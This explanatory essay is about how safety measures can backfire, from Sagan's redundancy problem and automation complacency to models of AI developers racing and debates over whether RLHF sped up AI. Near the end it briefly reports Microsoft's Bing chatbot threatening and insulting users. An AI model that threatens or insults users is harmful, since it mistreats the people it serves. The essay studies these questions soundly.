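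Perrow's theory fits the Fermi reactor better than it fits the MAX or Chernobyl. It describes combinations of failures that nobody could have foreseen. But a Boeing test pilot foresaw the danger of MCAS, and Soviet engineers measured the effect of the rods three years before the disaster. Complexity may have made these warnings easier to miss, but both organisations could have acted on them with ordinary engineering, such as making MCAS read the second sensor.

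### Sagan's problem with backups

Engineers usually protect against failure with redundancy, which means having more than one of something important. If a pump fails one day in a hundred, two independent pumps should both be out only one day in ten thousand. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned this reasoning in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which he wrote when American officials were considering more guards for nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He described three ways backups can make a system less safe.

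*A common cause can defeat all the backups.* A guard who is a traitor does more damage than one who falls asleep, and hiring more guards raises the chance of hiring a traitor. Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her in 1984. In a hypothetical example, a plane can fly on one engine. On any flight, each engine has a 1 percent chance of stopping and a 0.01 percent chance of exploding and destroying the plane.

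| Engines | Crashes per million flights because all engines stop | Crashes per million flights because one explodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 | 300 | 301 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 400 | 400 |

The second engine makes the plane much safer, the third doesn't help, and the fourth makes the plane more dangerous. An engineer who considered only the risk of engines stopping would keep adding more.

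*People check less carefully when someone else is also checking.* In 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq and killed 26 people. The lead pilot had mistaken the helicopters for Iraqi ones. His wingman was supposed to check, but could not identify them and did not say so clearly. The crew of a radar plane, whose job included keeping track of friendly aircraft, did not intervene. Everyone had some reason to think that someone else had confirmed whose helicopters they were.

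*Operators take more risks when they expect a backup to protect them.* This is risk compensation by an organisation. Two rubber rings sealed each joint in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged rings on earlier flights, but managers kept launching, partly because they counted on the second ring if the first one failed. But the second ring was not independent of the first. On a very cold morning in January 1986, both rings in one joint stiffened, and seven astronauts died.

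### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory suggests. One was the aircraft carrier, where crews land jets in quick succession on a crowded, moving deck. Several people watch each landing, and even a junior sailor can call it off. The researchers argued that this redundancy works because crews train constantly and the navy rewards people for admitting mistakes. In one well-known story, a sailor reported losing a tool on deck, and the planes in the air had to divert to bases on land. The next day his commander praised him in front of the crew.

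Sagan tested this more hopeful view against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). There had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, but he found many more close calls than he had expected. One involved a bomber that the air force kept circling over its missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar stopped transmitting, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. In 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base, carrying four hydrogen bombs. The crash set off the conventional explosives in the bombs but did not cause a nuclear explosion. The bomber was there to prevent a false alarm, but if it had hit the radar and caused a nuclear explosion, the accident would have looked exactly like an attack.

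Airlines are the best evidence against Perrow. Modern airliners are much more complex than those of the 1960s and carry far more automatic protection, yet flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reis calculated in 2024 that a passenger's chance of being killed on a commercial flight fell worldwide from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, weather forecasts and training explain some of this improvement, but so do safeguards such as alarms that warn pilots they are about to fly into the ground.

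Some of aviation's safeguards have contributed to crashes, and the industry has usually fixed them afterwards. In 2002 two planes were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. A collision-avoidance device in one cockpit told the pilots to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The other crew's device told them to descend too, and they did. The planes collided, killing 71 people. Regulators then clarified that pilots must follow the device when it conflicts with the controller. Airlines can learn from accidents because they make tens of millions of flights a year and independent investigators publish what they find. An industry that has few accidents to study, or keeps them secret, should not expect the same improvement, even if it has as many safeguards.

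### Watching a machine that almost always works

Automation often leaves people with the job of watching for its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people are bad at this. They can't concentrate for long on a screen where nothing happens, and they get little practice at the task they may suddenly have to take over.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues had volunteers fly a simple simulator, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers also had to catch any engine faults the system missed. They caught only about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it kept changing. When watching the engines was their only task, they missed hardly any. So they could spot the faults, but when they had other tasks, they turned their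 attention to work that seemed to need it more. This is known as *automation complacency*, although it may be a sensible way for a busy person to divide attention.

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people without an automatic aid responded correctly to 97 percent of a set of important events. People with an aid that missed those events responded to only 59 percent, even though they had accurate instruments in front of them. Mosier, Skitka and others later found that people working in pairs made about as many of these errors as people working alone, which is what we would expect from Sagan's argument about shirking.

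These were simulations, but the same thing happens on real roads. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber had recently reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking during self-driving so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other.

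### Do partly automated cars crash less?

Many ordinary cars can now steer and control their speed on a main road, as long as the driver keeps watching. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), published studies of Nissan and BMW cars with such systems. HLDI found no convincing sign that partial automation reduced insurance claims beyond what simpler features, such as automatic emergency braking, already achieved. In theory it should have prevented more crashes, since the software doesn't get tired or drift out of its lane.

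IIHS found fewer crashes among Nissans with partial automation. But the difference was just as large on slower roads, where drivers would seldom have been using it, so the cause was probably something else about the cars or their owners. The studies did not find that partial automation caused more crashes either. IIHS's president, David Harkey, compared it to power windows, a convenience rather than a safety feature. It may show no safety benefit because drivers pay less attention when using it, or because it adds little to what automatic braking already does.

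Another IIHS study in 2024 shows how drivers' attention might slip. Fourteen people drove a Tesla for a month and covered about 12,000 miles with its Autopilot system on. The car gave them more than 3,800 warnings to pay attention. They learned to respond quickly, and over time they fitted their distractions into the gaps between warnings. The warnings probably prevented long lapses, but drivers also learned from them how much inattention the system allowed.

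Automatic emergency braking has a much better record. IIHS has found that it roughly halves the rate at which cars hit the one in front. It reverses the roles, since the person drives and the machine watches for mistakes. The machine doesn't get bored, and it almost never intervenes, so drivers have little chance to start relying on it, whereas they notice antilock brakes far more often.

Whether a monitor helps overall depends on how much other people relax. Suppose an operator working alone misses 20 percent of dangerous faults. With a monitor, the operator relaxes and misses 67 percent, roughly as the volunteers did in Parasuraman's experiment. If the monitor catches a share *c* of the faults, and its misses are unrelated to the operator's, then the share that gets past both is

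(1 − *c*) × 67%.

A monitor that catches 90 percent of faults reduces misses from 20 percent to about 7 percent, but its designers would have predicted 2 percent if they expected the operator to stay alert. A monitor that catches 70 percent makes almost no difference, and one that catches half makes things worse. If the monitor and the operator tend to miss the same faults, the monitor has to catch an even larger share to break even.

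This calculation applies whether the monitor is a co-pilot, a sensor or an AI model. It leaves out any damage the monitor does by acting when nothing is wrong, as MCAS did. Testing the monitor alone can't show how much the people around it have relaxed, so airports test the screener and the machine together. Their X-ray scanners occasionally add a fake image of a gun or a bomb to a real bag, which measures how many weapons the screeners miss and gives them a reason to keep looking.

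## Under what conditions does making something safer raise the total risk?

In most of the cases so far, people used up only part of the safety they gained. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Trammell (2024) describes a simple model in which a developer of artificial intelligence responds to better protection by taking so much more risk that death becomes more likely, even though the developer wants to survive and understands the risks perfectly.

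### A developer that wants to survive

The developer decides how capable a system to deploy, a level that Trammell calls C. Other people have already done an amount of safety work, S. The system then either turns out to be safe or causes a catastrophe that kills everyone, which counts as zero. The chance of survival is

P = exp(−C/S),

where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. A system with C = 0 is certain to be safe. It need not be useless, because C counts only the capability beyond the point where a catastrophe becomes possible. Past that point, more capability lowers the chance of survival, and more safety work raises it for any given capability.

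If everyone survives, the outcome is worth C + k to the developer, where k is the value of life without the risky technology. The developer therefore wants to make

exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

as large as possible. A little more capability increases the second part by a proportion 1/(C + k) and shrinks the first by a proportion 1/S. It pays to keep going until the two are equal, which happens when C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, no amount of capability is worth the risk, and the developer stays at zero. Otherwise the chance of survival is

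exp(−(1 − k/S)).

When k is positive, k/S shrinks as S grows, so more safety work leads to a lower chance of survival. With k = 1, the numbers are:

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 |

When safety work doubles from 2 to 4, the developer could double its capability (C) from 1 to 2 and keep the same 61 percent chance of survival. Instead it triples its capability. At first, the value of the life it already has (k) is half of what it stands to lose, which is a good reason for caution. As C grows, k becomes a smaller share of the total, so the developer has less reason to be cautious.

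Trammell compares this to a government that pays for better carrot farming. Carrots become cheaper, and shoppers who think carrots and potatoes are much the same buy more carrots and fewer potatoes. In the model, the developer gains capability by giving up some of its chance of survival, and safety work reduces how much it must give up for each gain. If the developer treats capability and survival as close substitutes, safety work can lead it to choose more capability and a lower chance of survival.

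The result depends on k. If k is zero, the developer thinks life without the technology is no better than the catastrophe, and survival stays at 37 percent however much safety work anyone does. This is a full offset, as in Wilde's theory that drivers return to a fixed level of risk. If k is negative, the developer would rather die than do without the technology. Safety work then helps, because the developer was already so reckless that it had little caution left to give up. With k = −1, survival rises from 14 percent at S = 1 to 33 percent at S = 10.

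### When there is nothing more to gain

The table assumes that more capability is always worth having. In practice, building a more capable system eventually costs more than it brings in, even if the system carries no risk. Suppose this happens at C = 3. The developer reaches that limit when S = 4, and further safety work no longer leads it to increase capability. Survival then recovers to 78 percent at S = 12 and 90 percent at S = 30.

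The chance of survival therefore follows a U-shape, which Trammell illustrates with aircraft. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be very few crashes. The first improvements made flying safe enough to become common, and more people died in crashes. Later improvements had much less of this effect, because an airline gains little from flying recklessly beyond a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved. Since the 1970s, the risk to each passenger has fallen much faster than the number of passengers has grown.

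Whether the safety work backfired depends on where the comparison starts. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent at S = 30, up from zero at S = 1, where the developer kept to the safe system. But raising S from 4 to 30 almost doubles the chance of survival. People who build safety tools can't undo the improvements that made a technology attractive, so they need to know whether making it safer from that point would raise or lower the risk.

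### Who loses

The developer's expected payoff rises throughout, even as its chance of survival falls. It could have kept its capability unchanged and benefited from the lower risk, so if it chooses another option, that option must have a higher expected payoff.

Other people may see it differently. Imagine a bystander who values ordinary life as much as the developer does but gets only a tenth of the benefit from the technology. With k = 1 and the limit at 3, their expected payoffs are:

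| Safety work (S) | Chance of survival | Developer's payoff | Bystander's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 1.89 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 3.62 | 1.18 |

The bystander is worse off than at the start until S passes 11. The loss falls on people who gain less from the technology or care more about survival, such as those who give more weight to future generations. One commenter on Trammell's post doubted that AI developers and safety researchers differ much in their values, and thought they mostly disagreed about how large the risks are. Trammell thought their values did differ, but agreed that disagreement about the facts could matter more.

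A developer can also hurt itself by overestimating how much safety work has been done. If it believes the amount is twice what it really is, it chooses C = 2S − k. At S = 1, it should leave the risky technology alone, but it deploys a system with C = 1 and gives everyone, including itself, a 37 percent chance of survival. The painted crosswalks may have misled pedestrians in the same way.

### What has to be true for a backfire

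Safety work can backfire in this way only if the developer is showing a lot of restraint, deploying much less than it would if safety were no concern. Life without the technology must also be good enough to make that restraint worthwhile. Trammell's example is heroin, which many people would presumably enjoy but avoid because it is so dangerous. It kills fewer people than alcohol. If chemists made it as safe as alcohol, Trammell thinks it would probably become more popular than alcohol and eventually kill more people. Restraint also helps explain why NASCAR drivers compensate more than commuters.

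The response must also be quick. If a company has already decided what to release this year, a safety improvement made now reduces the risk until the company can change its plans. This delay also makes compensation hard to measure. A researcher who sees no change a month after publishing a safety method has learned very little about what companies will do in three years.

Even when all these conditions hold, how badly safety work backfires depends on how quickly danger grows with capability, which nobody has measured. Trammell also considers a curve, P = 1 − C²/S, on which the first steps past the safe level add very little risk. With k = 1 and no limit on capability, survival falls only from 80 percent at S = 5 to 75 percent at S = 16, and never below 67 percent. On another curve he mentions, P = S/(C + S), the developer goes straight to its capability limit as soon as S passes k. If that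 limit is 3, survival drops from 100 to 25 percent, then climbs as S increases. Safety work can backfire on all of these curves, but the losses range from mild to disastrous.

The effect also depends on the kind of safety work. In the basic model, each unit of S helps a very capable system more than a modest one, which encourages the developer to deploy a more capable system. Work that makes only the modest system safer gives the developer another reason to stick with it. Trammell therefore favors safety work that protects the systems companies were going to deploy anyway, without making it much safer to deploy the ones they were afraid to release.

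Another commenter questioned whether any of this applied to AI in 2024, arguing that companies were not holding back much and might never do so. If a company is already going as fast as it can, safety work can't make it go faster, so the work just reduces risk. Trammell agreed that companies were showing little restraint at the time, and did not claim to know whether compensation was a serious problem for AI. But he thought there was a good chance that companies would hold back more once they could build systems that offered enormous benefits if they worked and carried large risks. A company holding back such a system would have much more to gain from a safety improvement that let it go ahead. Determining whether AI companies have since reached that point requires evidence of how they behave, which a model can't provide.

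The commenter also pointed out that if most developers start to hold back, the main danger will come from whichever one most underestimates the risk. Much safety research helps people agree on how large the risk is. Such research can increase restraint because it changes what developers believe about a system without making the system safer.

All of this assumes that developers weigh safety against capability and look for the best tradeoff. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that this is realistic for a well-meaning company in a hurry, but much less so for one that adopts safety measures to satisfy regulators, staff or the public. Such a company will adopt whatever reassures them with the least burden to itself. If a measure reassures people without making the system safer, the company may be able to deploy more with no gain in safety,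 which is worse than any outcome in the basic model.

### When developers have rivals

Trammell's developer can stop whenever it likes, but real developers worry about being overtaken. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* describes a hypothetical breakthrough that lets anyone align many AI systems with little loss of performance. Its discoverers tell every relevant company and government. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

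Modeling Cooperation built the app with Robert Trager, based on a model by Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. The group explains that companies can use the safety breakthrough to improve performance. Each company could build the same system as before with less risk, or a stronger system at the old level of risk. A company that doesn't build the stronger system may lose to one that does.

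A much simpler race shows how the whole benefit can disappear. Suppose two firms choose capabilities C₁ and C₂, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total. Everyone survives with probability exp(−(C₁ + C₂)/S), where a higher S means safer technology. The winner gets 1 if everyone survives, and all other payoffs are zero. When both firms have capability C, a small increase by one firm raises its chance of winning by a proportion 1/(2C) per unit of capability and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. These effects balance at C = S/2, where neither firm wants to change its choice. Total capability is then S, so the chance of survival is exp(−1), or 37 percent, however large S is.

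Each firm in this race wants capability only to beat the other. A firm with no rival would win the same prize with the least capable system it could build, and would take almost no risk. The firms would also take less risk if they minded losing less. When second place is worth half as much as winning, the chance of survival is 72 percent, but it still doesn't improve as S increases.

Safety work becomes beneficial again if the firms can't go any faster. Trager and his co-authors call this point the *performance boundary*, where further performance is too expensive to be practical. In the simple race, if neither firm can go beyond C = 3, safety work begins to help once S passes 6, and at S = 30 the chance of survival is 82 percent. A large safety breakthrough may therefore help a lot even when small ones would not help at all. According to Modeling Cooperation, safety research may be most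 useful when companies don't care much about safety, because those companies are already at the boundary.

It is less clear whether a shared breakthrough could make things worse, rather than just fail to help. In the safety-performance model it can, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides the winner. Modeling Cooperation considers this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of races between states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, gives the possibility more weight. It finds that when rivals are avoiding the riskiest technologies, compensation will weaken or reverse the effect of making those technologies safer.

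Making something safer can raise the total risk when the choice is between a few distinct options. Suppose a state can deploy a cautious version of a weapon with a 5 percent chance of disaster or a powerful version with a 30 percent chance, and it chooses the cautious one. If engineers then reduce the powerful version's risk to 20 percent and the state switches as a result, the risk rises from 5 to 20 percent. If the state had already been using the powerful version, the same work would have cut the risk by a third.

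Making something safer can backfire only if danger was holding people back, and competition can also remove that restraint. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Spreading the same resources over more firms makes them put more into speed and increases the risk of catastrophe. In large enough markets, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), a firm that drops out would suffer in a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

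Trammell's developer would never do that, because it would choose C = 0 if the technology looked too dangerous. Competition increases the danger but can also make safety work less likely to backfire, since firms already racing as fast as they can have no restraint left to give up. Making their systems safer would then do more good than the same work done for a careful monopolist, although everyone would be better off with the monopolist.

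The effect on risk also depends on who receives the help. Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety improvement available only to the leader can reduce risk even where a shared one would not. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their computing power between performance and safety. If one of them gets a large enough subsidy, its rivals can hardly compete, and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. But a small subsidy can increase risk by intensifying the race. Subsidizing one developer would also require someone to choose the right one and trust it with the lead.

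### A race played for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race of this kind. It analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe move took a player one step forward, while an Unsafe move took them a step and a half and immediately earned them more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one in five chance of being the last.

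The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, or half that in a tie. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback depended on how often the player had chosen Unsafe, and its maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent in different groups.

Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the strongest predictor was the rival's last move. When two players were level, a player who had just played Safe had almost twice the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had played Unsafe. Reacting to rivals in this way could make a race more dangerous even if nobody in it likes taking risks.

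The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is rather fragile. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. When both players had just played Safe, being behind was linked to more Unsafe moves, but the link was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead didn't seem to encourage caution. Each move also depended on everything earlier in the race, so the study can't show that falling behind caused the unsafe choices.

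Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. One was that people's general taste for risk would predict their choices. The other was that players would choose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk was 60 percent than when it was 90 percent, which would have been evidence of risk compensation. There was no detectable difference, so the safety improvement of reducing the maximum from 90 to 60 percent should have lowered players' chance of a setback by about a third. The group with a maximum of 10 percent, which the researchers added later, does seem to have chosen Unsafe more often, though not clearly so after the first round.

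A short game for small sums can't show how an AI company would behave, and the setback hurt only the player who took the risk. Still, the experiment is better evidence that rivals provoke each other than that people in a race offset every safety improvement by taking more risk.

### Does safety only postpone the fall?

So far, safety work has backfired only when someone responded to it by taking more risk. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* (2024) that it could backfire even without such a response. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. With the chalk, she will climb higher before she falls, and may die. It would be wrong to give her the chalk, even though it is a safety device.

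Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will certainly suffer a safety failure at some point. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to turn out.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
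4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

If all four premises are true, we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who finds the conclusion absurd to say which premise is false. They don't object to door locks or sterilised surgical instruments, since locking a door doesn't help burglars become more powerful.

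The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Suppose AI will fail when its power is 2 if nobody intervenes, and a safety measure would delay the failure until its power is 5. If harm is proportional to power, the measure makes the harm two and a half times as large. But if the measure also creates a more than 60 percent chance that AI never fails, it reduces the expected harm. The argument can still hold when failure is uncertain, but whether it does depends on numbers that nobody has.

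Cappelen and colleagues call people who reject this premise optimists, and offer three reasons to doubt them. Safety measures depend on fallible programmers, regulators and switches. Near-perfect safety is also much harder to achieve than destruction, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the wall. And even if AI helps improve safety as fast as it becomes more dangerous, the balance between safety and danger will fluctuate, and a single bad moment could be enough to cause catastrophe. In a later reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also defend their doubts that people will align very powerful AI.

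The three obstacles are good reasons to expect some risk every year, but they don't make failure certain. If the risk stays at 10 percent a year, a failure will come sooner or later. If it starts at 10 percent and halves every year, the chance of ever having a failure is only about 19 percent. Airlines have reduced their risk for half a century while relying on fallible people. AI might be harder to make safe than aircraft, but the three obstacles don't show that its risk can't keep falling.

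The second premise has a different weakness, because it judges everything by the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They imagine a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, the first attack will be much larger than it would have been, but you should obviously still save the village. They reply that AI is less predictable than this terrorist. A small disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one, and a good safety record might attract money that brings the worst disaster closer. Both are possible, but they are additional claims about how people would react, and the original argument was supposed to work without them.

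A climber's fall can't get worse once it is high enough to kill. Similarly, if AI can already cause the worst possible outcome, postponing failure doesn't make it worse and gives people more years of life. Cappelen and colleagues accept this about the climber but doubt that the harm from AI has such a limit, since AI might do something worse than kill everyone.

The paper considers two other defences of safety measures across several climbs. The first is that people may learn more from a more serious first failure. The paper replies that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb, but this overlooks how lessons from one climb can make the next one safer. Still, small failures can teach people too, so the hope of learning is not a strong reason to prefer a big one. The second defence is that AI may do enough good before it fails to justify the eventual harm. The paper rejects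 this as too speculative to rely on, though it accepts the same reasoning for air travel, where larger planes cause deadlier crashes but most people think the benefits are worth it.

Some safety measures soften the fall, like a net under a climber, which doesn't help her get any higher. Cappelen and colleagues reply that protection against a very powerful AI would depend on the same fallible people and might still encourage developers to go further. They concede more about handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber get higher but also give her something to grab as she falls, so she may end up less badly hurt. Many real safety measures are probably more like these handles than like chalk, which only delays the fall.

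A reader commenting on the LessWrong page for *AI Safety* objected that the climbing example very poorly represents the main measure some safety advocates want, which is to pause or halt AI development. Unless development later resumes faster than before, a pause doesn't make AI more powerful when it first fails, so the third premise doesn't apply. Cappelen and colleagues could accept this, since they list a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies their argument might support.

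## Has AI safety research made AI more capable, sooner?

Cappelen and colleagues' third premise was that safety measures leave AI more powerful when it first fails. That could happen even if developers never took more risk in response, because safety researchers might invent things that also make AI more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) introduced the term *capability externality* for a gain in an AI system's general ability that is a by-product of safety research, and warned that some attempts to make AI safer could bring its dangers sooner.

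To show that safety research made AI more capable sooner, someone has to establish that the research improved AI and that other people wouldn't soon have made the same improvement for commercial reasons. Most of the argument has been about RLHF, the training method behind ChatGPT.

### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions and reinforcing those that raise the score. This works well for video games, which come with a score, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a good backflip or a helpful answer. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train systems without such a formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. About 900 answers, which took one person less than an hour, were enough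 to teach the robot to do one. The paper came out of alignment research, where a central worry was that a powerful system would pursue whatever goal its designers wrote down, including the parts they got wrong.

With a language model, the method begins with people comparing outputs. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people rank them. Developers then train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those rankings. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is supposed to be

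P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The chance is 50 percent if the scores are equal, 73 percent if A is one point ahead, and 95 percent if A is three points ahead.

In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model toward higher scores. The reward model can grade millions of answers without further human ratings. But it only approximates what people like, and a language model trained against it for too long will produce answers that score well but read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts too far from where it started.

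### A small model that people preferred

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained to continue text rather than to answer questions. If someone asked it to explain gravity to a six-year-old, it might reply with a list of similar requests. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF, with comparisons from about 40 contractors, to produce the InstructGPT models. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training for even the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3.

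The small model followed instructions more reliably than GPT-3, but it had no more knowledge. On several standard tests of language ability, RLHF lowered scores a little until the researchers mixed some of the original training text back in. So the method mostly made existing ability easier to use. But customers pay for ability they can use, and a company that wanted to sell a chatbot could now get far more of it at very little cost.

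### The dispute of January 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer app up to that time. Microsoft invested billions more in OpenAI, and Google hurried to release a rival. Some people in AI safety who had feared a race to build powerful AI concluded that their field had helped to start one.

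In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work he had done at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argued that the simplest plausible plans for aligning AI have people judge what it does, perhaps with help from other AI systems. He expected simple versions of this to fail eventually, but thought researchers had to get one working before they could study how it failed. Before 2017, most of the researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in its deeper problems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same techniques.

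He thought the harm was small because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and other people were bound to develop RLHF once it mattered commercially. He "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also doubted that delay would have done much good, because he expected that without RLHF people would have underestimated language models for longer and then caught up in a rush. He compared trying to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes would stay painful and unpopular.

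Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disagreed. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their owners by saying offensive things, and RLHF gave companies a way to stop that. He doubted that rival companies had been about to do the same, because the only other lab he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI progress as an extra $10 billion of investment, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of that.

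The two of them then tried to estimate how much sooner the money would bring AGI. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5 percent of it. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka thought it was more like 8 to 16, reasoning that investment prompted by a chatbot is more likely than other AI spending to go toward AGI. If RLHF gets half the credit, it brought AGI forward by four to eight weeks on Habryka's figures and by at most two weeks on Christiano's.

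Habryka worried less about the number of weeks than about ChatGPT having drawn Google and Microsoft into the race, an effect nobody tried to estimate in weeks. He considered the two companies less careful than the labs already in the race and thought they would make regulation harder.

In response to Christiano's defence, another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, its benefits would have arrived anyway too, so the work made no difference in either direction. Christiano answered that doing something sooner still matters. He is right, but that applies to the harm as well as the benefit. What matters is whether having RLHF early helped safety researchers more than it sped up the race. Christiano admitted that it had helped them less than he expected. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, and was wrong about the size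 by a factor of about a hundred. The argument he found most compelling against his work having had much impact was that researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

### Would someone else have built ChatGPT?

People outside alignment research were already teaching language models to follow instructions. In September 2021 Google described FLAN, a model it had trained on dozens of existing tasks rewritten as instructions, and a month later the open research project BigScience released a similar model called T0. Neither was trained on human comparisons of model outputs. Google had also trained a fluent chatbot, LaMDA, partly on conversations that people had rated. It did this without reinforcement learning, but didn't release LaMDA to the public. Brad Knox and Peter Stone had trained simple agents to learn from human approval about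 a decade before Christiano's paper.

Later work showed that a good chatbot does not need RLHF. In 2023 researchers at Meta and several universities trained a model called LIMA on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples of good answers. In 65 percent of comparisons, people rated its answers as equal to or better than those of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. This supports but does not prove Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well, because LIMA started from a newer underlying model, and by then people had seen from ChatGPT what a good answer looked like.

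The history also partly supports Habryka. DeepMind used RLHF to build its 2022 chatbot Sparrow, but one of Sparrow's senior authors, Geoffrey Irving, had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models. So the best-known teams using RLHF on chatbots before ChatGPT all had links to one small group of alignment researchers.

Several people thought the chat window mattered more to ChatGPT's popularity than the training did. Developers had been able to pay for InstructGPT since January 2022, and the public hardly noticed, whereas ChatGPT was free and anyone could use it. But the example of Meta's BlenderBot 3 suggests that a chat window was not enough. That chatbot, which was as large as GPT-3 and had no RLHF, went online for free in August 2022 and didn't catch on. Its underlying model was weaker than OpenAI's, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

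The nearest thing to an experiment came in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened and insulted some of its first users. Habryka took this as a sign of the kind of chatbot companies would have had without RLHF, but he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

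The timing supports Christiano's view. OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT's success can't have made GPT-4 arrive sooner. GPT-4 would probably have attracted investors' attention by itself when OpenAI released it in March 2023, even if OpenAI had trained it to chat by some cruder method. RLHF therefore probably brought the boom forward by months rather than years. That may still be a lot, since Christiano and Habryka made their estimates before the boom had really begun, and by 2025 the largest American technology companies were spending around $400 billion a year on data centres and other capital projects.

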